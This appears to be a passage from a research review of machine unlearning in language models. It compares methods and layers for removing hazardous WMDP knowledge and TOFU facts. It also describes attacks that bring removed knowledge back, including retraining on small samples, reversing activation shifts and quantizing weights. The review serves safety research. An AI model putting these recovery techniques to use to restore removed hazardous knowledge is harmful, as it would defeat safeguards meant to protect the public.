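On WMDP, carefully selecting weights can make almost no difference. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) compares its selection method with plain gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict the forget set badly. Zephyr-7B scored 27.3% on biology and 41.5% on MMLU with the selection, and 26.8% and 40.8% without it. Choosing weights by the size of their gradients gave much the same result. The paper concludes that identifying harmful knowledge in the weights can be an effective approach, but plain gradient ascent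 did about as well without this step.

The most detailed comparison of weight types favors a different MLP matrix from the one that KUDA updates. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for unlearning that survives retraining in models of up to about one billion weights. The best targets were the first matrices of the MLP layers, including the gates where a model has them. Changing the down-projections, or the query and key matrices of attention, helped less and did more damage to the model's general performance.

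Their explanation is about how training works, not where knowledge is stored. An MLP layer adds up value vectors vᵢ, each multiplied by a coefficient mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x). The training signal for vᵢ is proportional to mᵢ, and the signal for the key kᵢ is proportional to the slope of f. If unlearning changes the key so that f outputs zero and is flat there, both signals are zero, and retraining on the same inputs can't easily switch the neuron back on. The value vector may still contain the knowledge. The first matrix, which contains the keys, could therefore be the best place to intervene even if the knowledge were entirely in the down-projection. Sondej and colleagues call for more work on which modules are the best targets.

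### Dangerous knowledge and toxic language

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that a method suited to unlearning dangerous knowledge may not suit other unwanted behaviour. They compared unlearning dangerous knowledge with unlearning toxic language in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. An objective like RMU's reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They then trained probes to find a toxicity direction at each layer and unlearned these directions in nine layers spread through the model, which reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

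Toxicity seems to be spread across many layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions found at different layers were mostly quite different. Changing one layer had little effect, but changing larger groups of layers often worked better, especially if they included middle and late layers.

For dangerous knowledge, one variant of RMU keeps the single-layer approach but uses cosine similarity instead of distance and lets training adjust α. Each method's score is a measure of forgetting multiplied by a measure of general ability, so higher is better. The variant scored 0.43 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.40 for RMU and 0.28 for the original model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored zero, probably because general ability fell to chance level.

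RMU scored 0.29 on Llama-3.1-8B, the same as the original model. Yet Fang and colleagues halved biology accuracy with RMU on a model of that name, as the table shows. The two studies may have used different layers, settings or variants of the model. A failure at one layer with one set of settings is poor evidence that the layer is unimportant.

Atil and colleagues varied the layers only for toxicity. For dangerous knowledge, they rely on earlier studies of how models recall facts, including one by Meng and colleagues. The results from Atil and colleagues support using different objectives for toxicity and dangerous knowledge, but do not show that hazardous knowledge is stored in the same layers as facts about landmarks or athletes.

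### Why success at a layer does not show storage there

A method can cause a large drop in WMDP accuracy by intervening in a part of the model that doesn't store the hazardous knowledge. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), which uses a model's made-up answers to guide unlearning, concludes from its WMDP results that such answers can help locate "compact intervention channels". That may be true even if the model doesn't store hazardous knowledge in those channels.

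The clearest counterexample is *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which redirects Zephyr-7B's activations at a chosen layer while the model runs and changes none of its weights. Cybersecurity accuracy fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and MMLU from 58.9% to 58.1%, which is about as good as KUDA's result on the same model. The method also needed a search to find a suitable layer, so even if a method works much better at one layer, that does not show that the layer stores the knowledge.

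Layers 4 to 9 may also work well because the model can recognize the topic by then and still has most of its processing ahead. In the first few layers, it may not yet have combined enough words to distinguish a passage on virology from any other text, so changes there affect its processing of all text. Near the end, earlier layers have already added much of the relevant information to the residual stream, and few layers remain for a disturbance to disrupt. These differences would favour early-to-middle layers even if the model stored hazardous knowledge evenly across its depth.

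None of these studies tests whether the early MLP layers store the knowledge or are only a convenient place to disrupt the model. In either case, accuracy should drop sharply when unlearning changes those layers. But if unlearning only disrupts the model, most of the knowledge should still be in the weights. Arditi and Chughtai's biology result fits this prediction better, while their cybersecurity result is more compatible with real removal.

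## Should the forgetting loss act on early or late layers?

Methods for removing hazardous knowledge usually compute their forgetting loss in the first third of the model, as RMU does at layer 7 of 32. Several studies of other kinds of knowledge got better results at much later layers, sometimes close to the output. The losses used in the two groups affect the residual stream differently, which may explain more of the disagreement than any difference in where the knowledge is stored.

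### What a loss at one layer can reach

A forgetting loss at layer l leaves the weights of later layers unchanged, so those layers can still rebuild the answer. Suppose layers 8, 12, 16 and 20 of a 32-layer model each add 2 points to the score of the right answer, for a total of 8 points. A loss at layer 10 that completely removes the answer from the residual stream lowers the score by 2 points, and later layers can still add the other 6. A loss at layer 20 can remove all 8 points.

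A loss at the output can also bring the score to zero, but training may do this by making layers 21 to 32 subtract 8, which leaves the four original contributions in place. Those last layers also help produce all other words, so changing them can damage the model's general ability to write.

This arithmetic applies to a loss that removes the answer, which should work best in late layers. RMU instead disrupts processing by scrambling the input to later layers. A loss of this kind needs many layers after it, so it should work best in early layers, even when the model and the knowledge are the same.

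### Where an answer is formed

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, tried to measure the layer at which an answer is complete. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on all of TOFU's fictitious authors and another, which they call the oracle, on all but 5% of them. The oracle represents perfect unlearning because it was never trained on the omitted 5%.

They then gave the oracle questions about the missing authors, together with the beginning of the right answer, and checked whether it predicted the next token correctly. It did so 61% of the time, presumably because many words in an answer follow from the ones before. They then took the residual stream at the last position after one layer of the first model, put this single vector into the oracle at the same layer, and let the oracle finish the computation. This raised its accuracy to 100%.

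The grafts already succeeded at intermediate layers. This is more informative than success at the last layer, where a graft would work almost automatically because little computation remains. The oracle had never learned the facts, so its remaining layers could not have supplied them, and the grafted vector must have contained the answer. Ordinary activation patching cannot show this, because the receiving model has usually learned the fact and may supply it itself.

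Kim and colleagues call the stage that builds the answer formation, and the stage that turns it into a word readout. They define the boundary between them for each token as

boundary = earliest layer ℓ such that a graft at ℓ, and at every layer after ℓ, gives the right token

If a graft works at layer 14, fails at layer 15 and works from layer 16 onwards, the boundary is 16. Among the 39% of tokens that the oracle could not predict on its own, the boundary varied widely. The paper concludes that no single layer suits a whole forget set.

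A fact can be stored in an early layer even when the boundary is late, because forming an answer involves more than looking up the fact. Suppose an MLP layer in block 8 adds an author's birthplace to the residual stream at the author's name, attention in block 18 copies it to the last position, and block 22 completes the word. The boundary is then block 22, although the fact is stored in block 8.

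### Choosing a layer for each input

A developer doesn't know the true boundary, so TULIP uses the logit lens to estimate it as the earliest layer from which the right token remains the top prediction at every later layer. The tuned lens, which corrects some failures of the logit lens, identified the true boundary less accurately. Kim and colleagues suspect that the tuned lens's extra training lets it predict the answer before the model has finished forming that answer.

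At the estimated boundary, TULIP minimizes

forget loss = cos²(h, w)

where h is the normalized residual stream and w is the row of the output matrix for the right token. A cosine of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.09, and the loss reaches zero when the two vectors are at right angles. A retain term penalizes changes to the stream at every layer on retain-set text, because a layer that forms one answer may read out another.

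When the loss acted on the same layer for every input, forgetting was best near the next-to-last layer. Kim and colleagues explain that a deeper loss covers the boundaries of more inputs, but also changes the readout layers of inputs whose answers form earlier. Utility stayed fairly stable, and they suggest that protecting it limited forgetting. Choosing the layer separately for each input worked better than the best fixed layer. Moving the loss before or after each input's boundary made the results worse.

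The same choice of layers helped other methods. NPO, which treats the answers in the forget set as negative examples and lowers their probability, normally computes its loss at the output. Moving the loss to each input's boundary raised NPO's forgetting score from 0.39 to 0.55 and its utility from 0.86 to 0.95. RMU's forgetting score rose from 0.09 to 0.39, with almost no change in utility.

These scores need some caution because they are p-values. TOFU's forget quality comes from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model and the oracle differ in the probability they assign to wrong answers relative to right ones. P-values of 0.5 and 0.9 both mean that the test found no clear difference, so the higher score is not proof of better forgetting. The test also detects smaller differences when it has more questions, so scores may be lower on the 10% split, with 400 questions, than on the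 1% split, with 40, even if the quality of the forgetting is the same.

The layer comparisons also come from a single training run, which used the same random seed that Kim and colleagues used to tune the methods. TULIP scored 0.997 in that run but averaged 0.89 over three runs. Its lead over the other methods on this model is still large, since RMU averaged 0.14 and NPO 0.24. The narrower claim that choosing a layer for each input beats the best fixed layer has less support, because it rests on the single run.

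### Why random steering weakens at depth

In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) applied RMU at each layer of Zephyr-7B from 3 to 31, with c, the length of its random target, fixed at 6.5. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31.

They traced the difference to the length of the vectors. In the early layers, the vectors for hazardous text were shorter than the target length of 6.5, and training stretched them towards it. In the later layers, the vectors were already longer than 6.5, their length did not change, and the forget loss failed to converge. This fits the earlier suggestion that RMU works by making vectors too long for later layers to process, because a target shorter than the original vector cannot lengthen it.

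Their variant, Adaptive RMU, makes the target a multiple of each vector's original length:

target = β · ‖h_orig‖ · u

Here u is the random direction, and β is 5 in the main results, so each vector gets a target five times its length. Compared with RMU, scaling the targets this way lowered average biology accuracy by a further 15.6% at layers 11 to 31 and 13.1% at layers 3 to 10. For cybersecurity, the further reductions were 9.6% and 3.6%, respectively.

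RMU's preference for early layers therefore comes partly from keeping c fixed. A search over layers with one value of c will favour those where that value is large enough, regardless of where the model stores its knowledge of biology. Depth may still matter because deeper layers need a larger disturbance to produce the same effect. Huu-Tien and colleagues found that deeper layers of the original models reacted less to a disturbance of fixed size.

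### Early and late updates with the loss at the output

Ranjan and colleagues varied which layers were updated and kept the loss on the model's output. Their method, FOM-UL, changes only the layers with the highest forget-to-retain gradient scores. They compared several groups of layers on TOFU facts in Llama-3.2-1B. Residual memorization measures how closely the model's text still matches the forgotten answers, and utility applies a similar measure to answers it should keep. Both range from 0 to 10.

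| Layers updated | Residual memorization | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | 2.90 |
| Four early layers | 4.80 | 2.05 |
| One late layer | 2.35 | 2.85 |
| Four middle-to-late layers | 1.42 | 2.91 |
| Eight layers, mostly middle-to-late | 1.30 | 2.90 |
| Twelve layers, early to late | 1.28 | 2.80 |

The fairest comparison is between the two groups of four layers. Updating the early layers removed 17% of the measured memorization and reduced utility by almost a third. Updating the middle-to-late layers removed 76% without reducing utility. But the early layers were chosen only by position, while the middle-to-late layers also had high gradient scores, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of the score.

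One late layer also did far better than four early ones. This would be expected if late layers can suppress an answer just before the model produces it, whether or not they store it. In Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment, the later layers suppressed answers even though the facts were stored elsewhere. The FOM-UL results are therefore good evidence of where an output loss can easily change behaviour, but poor evidence of where knowledge is stored.

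### What unlearning changes in multilingual models

An output loss can change every layer, but its effects seem to appear mostly in the later ones. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the facts, then trained it to prefer "I don't know" replies for 1% of the fictional authors. For each question, the residual streams before and after unlearning stayed closely aligned through the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the later ones.

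*PrivUn* (2026) reports a similar pattern for private information. With NPO, the similarity between the original and unlearned streams stayed above 0.98 until layer 24, where it dropped sharply. *PrivUn* recommends applying the loss to hidden layers from about layer 20, which made forgetting more thorough than applying it at the output did.

Small changes in many layers can accumulate in the residual stream and become visible only in late layers, so late divergence doesn't prove that the late weights changed most. Similarity is also an insensitive measure, because even unrelated questions produce similar vectors. When Xiang and colleagues plotted the main directions of variation instead, the two versions separated from about layer 10 for Chinese questions, though less clearly for English ones.

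A recovery test gives stronger evidence that the facts survived. Xiang and colleagues unlearned a different set of authors, measured the average shift this caused in the activations, and reversed that shift in the original unlearned model. This restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma-2-9B without any retraining. They chose the reversal strength that recovered the most, so these figures are upper estimates for this attack. The reversal did not contain the forgotten answers, so they must still have been in the model.

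In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) compared applying the forgetting loss at an early layer and at a late one. They tried to remove high school chemistry from Llama-3.1-8B with RMU, training on text in English, Spanish and Portuguese. With the loss at layer 2, chemistry accuracy in English fell from 86% to 2%. Accuracy on history and law, which the model should have kept, also fell from 84% to 63% in English. In German, which was not in the training text, it fell from 58% to 1%. With the loss at layer 30, English accuracy did not change on chemistry or on history and law.

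They infer that early layers hold representations shared by all languages, and that by layer 30 the model has already retrieved the knowledge. They therefore choose a layer between 8 and 23, where translations of the same question produce similar vectors. But both of their extreme results have other possible explanations. The questions have four choices, so an accuracy of 1% or 2% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, and the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The failure at layer 30 could come from a target vector that was too short, as it did for Huu-Tien and colleagues.

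### Why the studies favour different depths

| Study | Knowledge | Loss site | Update site | Depth favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | WMDP | Last selected layer | Four MLP layers | About layers 4 to 9 of 32 |
| Huu-Tien and colleagues | WMDP | One hidden layer | That layer and the two before | Layers 3 to 10 of 32, if c is fixed |
| Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu | School chemistry | One hidden layer | That layer | Layers 8 to 23 of 32 |
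| Kim and colleagues | TOFU | One layer for all inputs | All layers up to the loss | Near the next-to-last of 32 |
| Ranjan and colleagues | TOFU | Output | Selected layers | Middle to late, of 16 |

The pattern fits the distinction between disrupting and removing. The methods in the first three rows push the residual stream away from its normal state, and they favour early or middle layers. The methods in the last two rows lower the score of particular answers, and they favour later layers. But the type of knowledge differs between rows in almost the same way as the type of loss, so the table cannot show which of the two explains the pattern.

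The best layer could well depend on the kind of knowledge being unlearned. TOFU answers contain specific tokens to suppress, while the virology papers in the WMDP forget set don't contain the test questions. Fine-tuning may also have put the TOFU facts in different layers from knowledge learned in the original training. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) proposes that facts like TOFU's are high-level features found in later layers, and that unlearning therefore works best there. This is still a hypothesis, and evidence on ordinary facts suggests that models look them up in the first half of their layers.

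The metrics also reward different outcomes. On WMDP, a model that produces gibberish on hazardous topics gets a near-perfect forgetting score. On TOFU, the best score goes to a model that gives plausible wrong answers, as a model never trained on the material would. RMU's random steering therefore suits WMDP much better than TOFU. Model size is a smaller complication, since layer 10 is past the middle of Llama-3.2-1B but in the first third of an 8B model.

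### One method, two very different scores

Kim and colleagues also tested TULIP on WMDP, where it beat their version of RMU, but that version was unusually weak. It left Zephyr-7B with 45.2% accuracy on the biology questions, compared with 29.2% in Fang and colleagues' experiments. The original model scored about 64% in both papers. If chance is 25%, RMU removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing in the first paper and about nine tenths in the second.

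The settings are a likely explanation. Kim and colleagues searched for RMU's layer only between 20 and 25, with c between 2 and 7. Huu-Tien and colleagues had found that RMU fails in that range of layers when c is 6.5. Kim and colleagues also gave the retain loss a weight of 1 instead of the usual 1,200, and used retain texts on biology and computing instead of Wikitext. They chose these texts because keeping closely related knowledge is a harder and more realistic task. The choice is reasonable, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those in other papers.

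| Method on Zephyr-7B | Source of the result | WMDP biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, layer between 20 and 25 | Kim and colleagues | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| TULIP | Kim and colleagues | 37.0% | 52.8% |
| RMU, layer 7 | Huu-Tien and colleagues | 28.8% | 56.8% |
| Adaptive RMU, layer 7 | Huu-Tien and colleagues | 23.7% | 55.0% |

RMU at layer 7 scores better than TULIP in both columns, though with an easier retain set. TULIP's advantage over a late-layer RMU is therefore no reason to move the loss to later layers when removing hazardous knowledge. The two papers' results for the same method also differ by 16 points, which is more than most of the improvements reported for new methods.

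### The attacks behind these results

Kim and colleagues tested their TOFU models with paraphrased questions and quantization. TULIP's forget quality fell from 0.89 to 0.81 with paraphrases, stayed at 0.92 with 8-bit weights and fell to 0.30 with 4-bit weights. They suspect TULIP's change to the weights was too small and localized to survive coarse rounding. RMU's score rose from 0.14 to 0.50 with 8-bit weights. Rounding is unlikely to have made the model forget more, so the rise is another sign that the measure is unstable.

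When Ranjan and colleagues tested FOM-UL, its residual memorization rose from 1.24 to 1.52 with paraphrases, 1.78 with adversarial prompts and 2.44 with 4-bit weights, still well below the original 5.80. They say it resists quantization because it makes larger changes to fewer layers. About 5.6% of the changed weights moved far enough to survive 4-bit rounding, compared with 0.7% when gradient ascent updated the whole model.

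Neither paper reports a relearning attack. Both tested whether the answer returns when the prompt or the precision of the weights changes, but a model could pass such tests by suppressing the answer in its late layers while still storing the fact. Retraining the model on some of the forgotten authors and testing it on the others would be a much harder test for both methods.

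## What does untargeted fine-tuning change, and how easily is it reversed?

Untargeted fine-tuning doesn't require a theory of where the model stores knowledge, so localization is only worth the effort if it makes unlearning harder to reverse. The usual untargeted methods are a weak baseline for testing this, because a little retraining reverses most of their effect. Stronger versions appeared in 2025 and provide a fairer comparison with localized methods.

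### Three losses

For a question in the forget set, the common unlearning losses all push down the probability that the model gives to the whole answer, but some push harder than others.

| Method | Forget loss | Weight of the push |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | ln p | 1 |
| NPO | (2/β) · ln(1 + (p/p_ref)^β) | 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β) |
| SimNPO | (2/β) · ln(1 + p^(β/n)) | (1/n) · 2p^(β/n) / (1 + p^(β/n)) |

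Here p_ref is the original model's probability for the same answer, n is the number of tokens in the answer, and β is a setting. The weight multiplies the gradient of ln p. All three methods normally add an ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. Without it, gradient difference becomes gradient ascent.

Gradient difference has no natural stopping point. Cutting an answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does cutting it from 0.05 to 0.005, so training keeps lowering the probability of answers the model has already stopped giving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. When they unlearned 1% of TOFU with gradient ascent, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got much worse. They proved that, in a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting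 point in proportion to the number of steps, while negative preference optimization moves them only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

NPO slows down because its weight shrinks as an answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, the weight starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the answer's probability is a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 at a hundredth. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

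One drawback of NPO is that every answer starts with a weight of 1, however well the model knew it. *Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimNPO to fix this. SimNPO drops the original model from the formula and uses p^(1/n), the typical probability of one token in the answer. With β = 1, a ten-token answer gets a weight of 0.095 if that probability is 0.9, but only 0.033, about a third as much, if it is 0.2.

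On 5% of TOFU, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO reached 0.79, but forget quality is a p-value, so these scores do not show that SimNPO forgot better. SimNPO's advantage is clearer on the most strongly memorized answers, where NPO's forget quality fell to nearly zero.

NPO and SimNPO both suppress wording much more than content. On the BBC news articles in MUSE, Fan and colleagues found that each method cut the recitation score from 58 to about 2 out of 100, far below the 21 scored by a model that had never trained on the articles. The score for answering questions about the articles fell from 63 to only 57 with NPO and 45 with SimNPO, both still above the 33 scored by the model that had never trained on them.

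### What changes inside the model

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of a model that produce the forgetting. They used gradient difference and DPO, the method NPO derives from, to unlearn ten well-known concepts from Llama-2-7B and ten from OLMo-7B. Then they restored parts of the original model, five layers at a time.

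The researchers restored the MLP layers' value vectors, the coefficients that scale them, or the attention outputs, and measured

recovery score = 1 − (error after restoring / error before restoring)

The error is the average squared difference from the original model's output scores over the next 30 tokens.

| Restored part | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, at any depth | Below 0.001 |
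| Attention outputs, middle and late layers | About 0.3 to 0.4 or more |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at the peak |

Hong and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes how the model retrieves knowledge and leaves the knowledge in the value vectors essentially as it was.

The score for value vectors is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If unlearning has pushed a coefficient to zero, restoring the value vector it multiplies has no effect, even if unlearning erased that vector too. The score for coefficients is stronger evidence. In that test, the layers combined the original coefficients with the unlearned value vectors and still came close to the original output, so those vectors cannot have changed much.

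But the restored coefficients came from a model that still knew the concepts, and in the last layers they probably already reflect the answer. The test therefore doesn't show that the unlearned model could still work out the answer itself. Value vectors in those layers may also help express an answer more than store it. The patching tests did not include NPO or SimNPO.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) cites *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong and others, 2024) as further evidence that existing methods suppress knowledge instead of removing it.

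Hong and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had broad side effects. With five fine-tuning methods, including NPO, the more a model's answers about the target concept changed, the more its answers to unrelated questions changed too. This link was weaker with MEMIT, which edits selected MLP layers. The result supports targeting as a way to limit side effects, but it doesn't show how long the forgetting lasts.

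### What retraining brings back

Retraining is a better test of what remains, because it copies nothing from the original model. In Deeb and Roger's test, the attacker retrains the model on some forgotten facts and then asks it about others. They ran the test on Llama-3-8B with four sets of facts. Three came from the model's original training: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions with little overlap. The fourth was the invented birthdays, which they had added by fine-tuning.

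Gradient difference and RMU clearly lowered accuracy on the facts they were meant to remove, while training on all the wrong answer choices for each question had less effect. The strength of each method was set so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5%.

After retraining, every method returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the three sets from pretraining. If the original model scored 70%, for example, the retrained model would score at least 62%, so its advantage over guessing would be at least about four fifths of the original's. Retraining still recovered much of the model's knowledge of the years even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%.

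The birthdays were the only facts that mostly stayed lost. Recovery rates were below 35% for gradient difference and training on wrong answers, but still high for RMU. If the original model still answered nearly every question correctly, a rate below 35% is close to what a model that had never seen the birthdays achieved. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which makes them easy to remove. They tested only one dataset of facts added this way, but the result adds to the doubts about TOFU, where NPO and SimNPO have their best results.

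How closely the forget set matches the test also matters. Gradient difference worked best when both used the same multiple-choice questions. RMU did better when the forget set covered related material that might not include the tested facts. For hazardous knowledge, a developer usually has only related material.

An attacker may not need any of the forgotten facts to restore unlearned knowledge. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examined attacks that use adversarial prompts or retraining on unrelated data, and found that unlearned information could return. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) builds on tests of both kinds of attack. Compressing an unlearned model by quantization can also restore knowledge.

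### Why the right outputs are not enough

According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning in AI agents, methods that update weights rely on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows. Lee and colleagues tested that assumption under ideal conditions.

Researchers trained a small model with 100 million weights on English and Korean text, then tried to remove its Korean. They also trained a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained the first model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages, instead of using an ordinary forget loss, until the two models behaved almost identically. This is about as good a result as any loss on a model's outputs can achieve. Yet when they retrained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster than the oracle.

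They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the oracle. It ended up with nearly the same outputs, but learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. The starting weights must therefore have made the difference. The researchers got the same result when they removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

The oracle also provides a baseline, which measurements of relearning speed usually lack. But Korean and arithmetic are skills, so the experiment doesn't show how many of a set of separate facts would survive.

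Any loss on the output has this problem, whichever weights are updated. Once the outputs match those of a model that never had the knowledge, the loss no longer drives changes to the remaining weights. A targeted method could still do better if it forced the change into the right weights.

### Unlearning for flatness

One way to strengthen an output loss is to ask that forgetting survive small changes to the weights. Fan and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimization, which replaces the forget loss with its worst value nearby:

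minimize over θ: max L_forget(θ + δ) + α × L_retain(θ), where the length of δ is at most ρ

θ stands for all the weights, and δ is a change an attacker might make to them. Finding the worst δ exactly would take too much computation, so the method takes a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest. To a first approximation, this adds ρ times the length of the gradient to the forget loss, so training tends toward weights where the loss is flat. The method requires an extra gradient computation at every training step. It helped little with ρ = 0.001 and interfered with forgetting with ρ = 0.1, so ρ was set to 0.01.

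The researchers then retrained Zephyr-7B on small random samples of the WMDP forget set and measured its biology accuracy. The recovered shares below are based on an assumed original accuracy of 64%.

| Retraining | NPO: accuracy | NPO: recovered share | Sharpness-aware NPO: accuracy | Sharpness-aware NPO: recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | – | 26% | – |
| 20 samples, one pass | 43% | 45% | 30% | 11% |
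| 20 samples, three passes | 63% | 97% | 41% | 39% |
| 60 samples, one pass | 63% | 97% | 55% | 76% |

Sharpness-aware NPO holds up much better than plain NPO against the weakest attacks, but retraining on 60 samples still restores most of the lost accuracy. It also did better than plain NPO when the retraining data came from news articles, school mathematics or film reviews. Adversarial prompts did not reduce its forgetting, but they substantially weakened plain NPO's.

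NPO itself causes most of the drop in MMLU score, which fell from about 58% before unlearning to 44% with plain NPO and 42% with the sharpness-aware version. RMU kept the score at 57%, but retraining reversed RMU more easily than sharpness-aware NPO. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7, while an attacker can change every layer. That would count against targeting, but the methods also differ in their loss functions and in how much they damage the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of which layers are changed.

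### Splitting the forget data

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) splits the forget data rather than the model. With three parts, A, B and C, for example, layered unlearning first removes A while training the model to keep B and C. It then removes A and B while keeping C, and finally removes all three.

The idea is that ordinary unlearning creates one mechanism that suppresses all three parts, A, B and C, so disabling it for B also brings back A and C. Layering should instead create separate mechanisms for A, for A and B, and for all three. Retraining on B would then disable the two mechanisms that cover B but leave the one that covers only A.

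A small classifier trained on points in a plane behaved much as this predicts. Retraining on B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but to only 30% after layered unlearning. The protection worked in only one direction, since retraining on A still restored accuracy on B to 96%.

Qian and colleagues then tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP questions. The retraining columns below show accuracy averaged over the held-out parts, using the retraining data that worked best for each part.

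| Method | Before attack | Retrained on questions | Retrained on source texts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28% | 45% | 51% | 57% |
| Layered RMU | 24% | 41% | 51% | 57% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 53% | 52% | 57% |
| Layered SimNPO | 31% | 44% | 43% | 55% |

On average, layering did not protect RMU against the most successful retraining on source texts. It worked better with SimNPO, where the attacks restored at most 13 points instead of 24. Texts chosen for one part of the questions might also contain information about another part, which would make retraining on texts look more effective than it is.

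The attacks used one learning rate and one batch size throughout, so a better-tuned attack might recover more. This happened when Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist fine-tuning. After searching more widely over learning rates and training lengths, they raised the RepNoise model's accuracy to the level they got by fine-tuning the original model.

Layering is also more work for the developer. Each stage needs its own training run and careful tuning, and the model has to learn to tell every pair of parts apart. Going from three parts to ten raises the number of pairs from three to 45. Qian and colleagues did not test retraining on unrelated data.

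### Copying the behaviour into damaged weights

The oracle experiment suggests a more thorough approach. If knowledge survives in the old weights after unlearning, a developer can train a model with new weights to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, which lack the unwanted knowledge. Lee and colleagues found that this step, called distillation, made retraining the knowledge much slower after unlearning with gradient difference, RMU or a method that makes the model's predictions on forget-set text as uncertain as possible.

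Distilling into random weights costs a great deal of computation. Their cheaper method, UNDO, damages the unlearned weights instead of discarding them:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets the amount of damage and β sets the scale of the noise, so they differ from the α in the retain loss and the β in NPO. The damaged model then trains on the unlearned model's outputs until it works properly again. More damage generally makes the forgetting harder to reverse, but the repair then requires more compute.

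On the language and arithmetic tasks, UNDO's strongest setting resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It needed 60–80% of the computation used to train that model, and required labeling only 0.01% of the training data. Sharpness-aware training and RepNoise both weakened considerably over 500 steps of retraining on these tasks, while UNDO was much more resistant.

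The WMDP result is less impressive. The researchers shrank every weight of Gemma-2-2B by a quarter, without adding noise, and distilled on 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. UNDO made the underlying unlearning methods more resistant to retraining across seven kinds of attack, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame the short distillation and expect developers with more computing power and data to do better, though they have not yet shown this on WMDP.

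### The baseline for targeted methods

A developer can slow the recovery of dangerous knowledge without knowing where it is stored, by using the sharpness-aware or layered versions. In the 2025 tests on Zephyr-7B, sharpness-aware NPO limited biology accuracy to 55% after retraining on 60 samples, compared with 63% for plain NPO. Layered SimNPO stayed at about 44% after the most successful retraining, compared with 53% for plain SimNPO. These scores are still well above the 25% expected from guessing, so neither version prevents recovery. They are a fair baseline for a targeted method, which should beat them under the same attack and at the same MMLU score. If the developer has enough compute to train the model again at length, the targeted method should also beat distillation.

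## Does editing the layers that look facts up resist relearning better?

The most direct evidence for targeting comes from Guo and colleagues, who edited facts in different parts of a model and then tried to bring the old facts back. Edits to the layers that look facts up resisted these attempts much better than edits guided by causal tracing. It is less clear that they did better than edits to the whole model, which need no localization.

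### The hypothesis

In the earlier basketball example, four MLP layers supply an athlete's sport and one later attention head copies it to the output. An edit that disables the head leaves the sport in the residual stream, where a different head may read it when the model answers a multiple-choice question. A little retraining on a few athletes could also repair the disabled head, which would restore the answers for all the others.

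Editing the four MLP layers would leave no information about the sport for any attention head to read. The hypothesis therefore predicts that edits to the lookup layers will still work when the question format changes and will survive retraining, and that a probe will recover less of the old fact afterwards.

### The experiment

Guo and colleagues used Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They drew facts from two sets, the sports of 1,567 athletes and the CounterFact facts for which the model gave the right answer with a probability above 50%. In the main tasks, they replaced 16 or 64 of these facts with false ones, for example by randomly assigning a basketball player one of the other two sports. In other tasks, they changed the sport of every athlete in one sport to golf, or edited 64 CounterFact facts in four batches.

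The training loss had three terms. The first falls as the model learns the false answers, the second is the usual retain loss, and the third protects the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

The groups differed only in which weights were trainable. One group contained the lookup MLPs, others contained the parts that causal tracing or attribution patching ranked highest, and another contained random parts. These groups all had the same number of weights, about 1.1 billion for 16 CounterFact facts. Further controls trained a random selection of MLPs, all the MLPs, or the whole model.

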